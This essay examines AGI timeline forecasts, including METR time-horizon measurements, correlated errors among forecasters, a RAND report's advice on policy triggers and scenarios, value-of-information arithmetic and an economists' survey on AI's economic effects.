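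It would be natural to base the weights on past accuracy, but no forecaster has a track record on AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who compared forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. These results favour Metaculus for forecasting next year's test scores, but they are much weaker evidence about a date in the 2040s.

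It makes more sense to weight the evidence differently for each question. For questions about software in the next two years, the task-length trend and recent company results should count far more than ESPAI. For HLMI, which includes wiring houses and caring for patients, the software trend leaves out most of the possible causes of delay, so a survey deserves more weight. The 2023 answers should still count for less than a newer survey that asks the same question, though.

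The task-length trend has also become harder to measure. METR estimates the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models complete almost all the tasks, even in an expanded set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

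*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The upper figure is about 12 times the lower one, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, the interval spans more than two years of progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, or only about two months of progress.

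The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on the length of tasks AI can complete. It now also extrapolates from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows how long those tasks must be before AI can replace programmers. Its forecasters then adjust the combined result by judgement. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of replacing programmers by January 2030. He lowered it to 60%, mainly to allow for things the model leaves out.

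### Forecasters read one another

If several forecasts agree, a planner may feel safer relying on them. How much safer depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. For n equally accurate forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent forecasts that would be just as useful is

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the errors of four forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, the four together carry only as much information as about 1.4 forecasts with unrelated errors (4/2.8). Nobody has measured this correlation for AGI forecasts, but there are reasons to think it is high.

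The AI Futures Project builds its model partly on METR's measurements, and LEAP asks its panelists to forecast the same measurements. Epoch AI wrote its review of the 2025 forecasts with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey under review. Todd, who reviews other people's forecasts, also sits on the LEAP panel. People in a small field ought to learn from each other, but an error in one influential dataset can spread to most of the others.

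Forecasters also defer to one another directly. Kokotajlo estimated that the extra speed programmers gain from AI doubles every five months. The survey data he was using suggested about three and a half months, but he chose a longer period partly because two colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. Deferring probably made his estimate better, but it also made the estimate less useful as a check on theirs.

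The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried to prevent this by not looking at the results while choosing most of the inputs.

Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in "multiple independent methods", but they also acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. The shift is still informative, but it deserves less weight than four independent findings would. Their own report may have a similar problem. Language models drafted most of its text, and the team checked for blind spots that the models might share.

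Forecasts can also influence the outcome they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip makers then used it as a schedule, because a company that fell behind expected to lose to its rivals. Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A forecast of early AGI could similarly speed its arrival by attracting investment.

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could also delay it. If a forecast of 2028 persuades governments to slow development and AGI arrives in 2035, the forecast will look wrong even if it was a good estimate of what would have happened without the slowdown. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. A planner who uses its dates has to estimate separately how likely a slowdown is.

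### What RAND recommends

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, written mainly for American policymakers, starts from the common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments might regulate in a panic. If the United States prepares now and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, the country will have paid early for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

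They also give the case against relying too heavily on this argument. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one. Rules written too soon may suit large companies that can afford the paperwork, shut out open-source developers, and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. And if any chance of catastrophe justifies more precaution, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding it.

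Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when powerful AI arrives. Some are useful on any timeline, such as building technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international talks. Others depend on the timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it isn't. They ask governments to state openly what timelines their policies are based on and to set times for reviewing those assumptions.

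They also match policies to different kinds of evidence:

| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous ability, planning for the shorter plausible timelines | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale |
| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Stopping and restarting programmes is expensive |
| Jobs and training | When economic effects appear, with the necessary systems already in place | Job losses and wages can be measured |

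For wider planning, they recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle without preparation. An agency could do the same with AI by testing its plans against several scenarios. In one, current methods lead to AGI by the early 2030s. In another, AGI needs new ideas and takes until the 2040s or later. In a third, AGI arrives early but the economy absorbs it slowly.

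Testing a plan against several scenarios can show whether it works only if AGI arrives in 2045. Planners still need probabilities, though. An agency that can prepare properly for only two of five scenarios must choose which two, partly by judging which are more likely. Sarma and colleagues consider it possible that AI progress will stall for years, but they do not describe that scenario in detail. Planners need it to estimate what early preparation might waste.

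Their conclusion that "robust investments dominate speculative bets" goes too far. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. A large testing agency does not meet that standard, because if AI stalls, the country would have done better to spend the money on hospitals. A measure can be useful on any timeline and still cost too much, and the report doesn't give the costs of the measures it lists. It does admit that not all its proposed research can be important at once.

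### Would anyone notice the triggers in time?

Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers, such as their two on multiweek software projects and the automation of more than half of AI research, but they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review of the plan and officials then decide what to do, though they may decide to wait.

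It may be hard to tell whether either event has happened. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work, five times the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable. By early 2026, around the time RAND published its report, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, such tasks would take a person many weeks or months. But the agents had very precise instructions, and the results were imperfect. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the trigger had already been met.

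The share of AI research that AI has automated is even harder for outsiders to measure, because companies keep the relevant records private. Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for those records. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made coding four times as fast on average. In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Newer tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to check employees' estimates against records of their work. Sarma and colleagues want companies to develop shared measures, though they recognise that no company wants to be the first to publish unflattering or commercially useful data.

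Even a clear trigger may leave too little time. Suppose it fires when AI can do an 80-hour project, and a government wants a new law in force before AI can do a 2,000-hour one, which is about a year's work. That is 4.6 doublings, which would take 32 months if each doubling takes seven months, but less than 19 if each takes four. In the faster case, if officials spend six months arguing about whether the trigger has fired and a year passing the law, they will have less than a month left, and the agency that enforces the law will still have to hire its staff.

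An earlier trigger gives more time to prepare but produces more false alarms. It is often better to do the slow, cheap parts of the work in advance. A government can draft the law, agree on who will judge the evidence and train a small staff now, and leave only the expensive or intrusive steps until the trigger is met.

### When a better survey would change nothing

A planner who is unsure of the date might want to pay for a better survey before acting. Whether the survey is worth the money depends on what the planner would do with the result.

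Suppose a foundation must choose between short research projects and a long training programme, and AGI will arrive in either 2032 or 2050. The table gives the value of each choice in millions of dollars. The short projects are worth less if AGI arrives in 2050 because some of their findings will be out of date by then.

| | AGI arrives in 2032 | AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Short projects | 60 | 40 |
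| Training programme | 0 | 100 |

If p is the chance of the early date, the short projects are worth 40 + 20p on average and the training programme is worth 100 − 100p. The two are equal when p is 50%, so the foundation should choose the short projects only if it thinks the early date is more likely than not.

The foundation currently puts p at 30%, so it prefers the training programme, which has an expected value of 70. If it could learn the true date, it would always choose correctly, and its expected value would be 30% × 60 + 70% × 100 = 88. Perfect information is therefore worth 88 − 70 = 18, and no survey could be worth more.

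Now suppose a survey points to 2032 in 80% of the cases where that date is right, but also in 40% of the cases where 2050 is right. A result of 2032 raises p to

(30% × 80%) / (30% × 80% + 70% × 40%) = 46%

This is a large change of opinion, but the resulting probability is still below 50%. The foundation would fund the training programme whatever the survey's result, so the survey has no value for this decision. Switching to short projects whenever the survey pointed to 2032 would lower the expected value from 70 to 67.6.

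A survey with a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 40% would raise p to 63%. The foundation would then switch, and its expected value would rise to 76. That survey would be worth up to $6 million if the result were immediate. If waiting a year for the result cut the value of everything by a tenth, the expected value would fall to 68.4, and the foundation would do better to act now without the survey.

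The same survey would not change the decision of a foundation that started at 10%, because even a result of 2032 would raise p only to 31%. No survey would help if one option were better whichever of the two dates was right. Better information is most useful to people who are close to switching plans and still able to.

New evidence can help a planner even if it makes the date of AI less certain. AI Futures Project said another year of data should narrow its forecast on average, but the uncertainty could easily grow. If AI turned out to be further away than expected, the possible dates would spread over more years. A planner could then have good reason to switch to long projects despite being less sure of the date.

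### Do experts disagree about the pace of AI or its effects?

Even if planners knew exactly when AGI would arrive, they would not know what would happen afterwards. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what it will do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Their main results come from 69 economists, whose answers they weighted to match the experience and location of the economists they had invited.

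Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave a probability for each case, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each case occurred. They also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the overall and rapid-case forecasts of the main outcomes.

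Karger and colleagues turned these answers into a curve for each person and pooled the curves. They then split the variance, a measure of how spread out the pooled forecast is, with a standard identity. If Y is economic growth and S is the pace of AI progress,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

E means an average. E[Var(Y | S)] is the spread that would remain, on average, if everyone knew the pace. Var(E[Y | S]) is the spread that comes from not knowing it. Each spread can be divided into people's uncertainty about their own forecasts and their disagreement with one another.

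| Economists' forecast | Own uncertainty about effects at a given pace | Disagreement about effects at a given pace | Own uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labor force, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

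For growth in 2030, disagreement of both kinds accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that disagreement is about what AI will do at a given pace. Most of the remaining variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found a more even split across LEAP's questions, with personal uncertainty and disagreement each accounting for about half.

Economists disagree about the pace of AI, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't expect the pace to matter very much. Their median forecast for annual growth in the years to 2030 was 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The pace would matter far more to the forecast of someone who expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth.

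The method has other limits. If two economists imagined different abilities when they read the "rapid" description, they would appear to disagree about economics when they really disagreed about AI. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small, since most written explanations showed similar interpretations of the scenarios. In an earlier analysis that they cite, Tom Cunningham concluded that the main disagreement was about AI and not about economics. The team also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' curves, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent.

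The result suggests that a more accurate AI timeline might reduce a finance ministry's uncertainty about growth only slightly, or even increase it. Learning that AI progress would be slow or moderate would reduce the standard deviation of the 2030 growth forecast by only 9%, from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points, while learning that it would be rapid would raise the standard deviation to 1.98. The ministry might gain more from studying how quickly businesses adopt AI and what happens to the workers it replaces. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agency that guards against engineered pathogens, which needs to know when a dangerous ability will exist, whatever happens to growth.

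### What surveys could ask instead

Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular decision would change that chance. A survey could instead ask experts how likely a catastrophe is by 2040 if governments require a licence to train the largest models, and how likely it is if they don't.

Survey questions about how a policy would change the risk need careful wording. Suppose governments would pass a licensing law only after a serious accident. After such an accident, the chance of catastrophe is 30% without the law and 20% with it. If there has been no accident, the chance is 5%. A respondent could honestly answer "20% if the law passes and 5% if it doesn't", which would make the law appear to quadruple the danger when it actually reduces it by a third.

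Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a policy might pass and estimate only its effect. The median economist thought that retraining support for workers displaced by AI would raise annual growth by 0.1 percentage points in 2030 and the share of adults in the labor force by 0.5 points. The median estimate for a universal basic income was no change in growth and a two-point drop in the labor force share. These are opinions and could all be wrong, but they concern policies a government could choose.

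Surveyors could help planners who use triggers by also asking researchers how long it will take to get from AI that can complete month-long software projects to full automation of AI research, or what they would expect to see two years before HLMI. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) used hypothetical results in a similar way, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked LEAP's panel what might enable or block AGI. If surveyors added milestones due within six to 24 months, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, they could also check which respondents understood the path to HLMI.

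Fewer people answer detailed questions because they take more time. The economic survey took about eight hours on average, and only 3% of the experts invited (147 of 4,866) finished it, even though it paid $100 an hour. ESPAI's short questionnaire had a 15% response rate. A long survey is better for learning how a few careful people reason, but what the field thinks is easier to learn from a short one. AI Impacts could still ask a random few hundred ESPAI researchers how much a specific law would change the risk, in place of one of the older questions.
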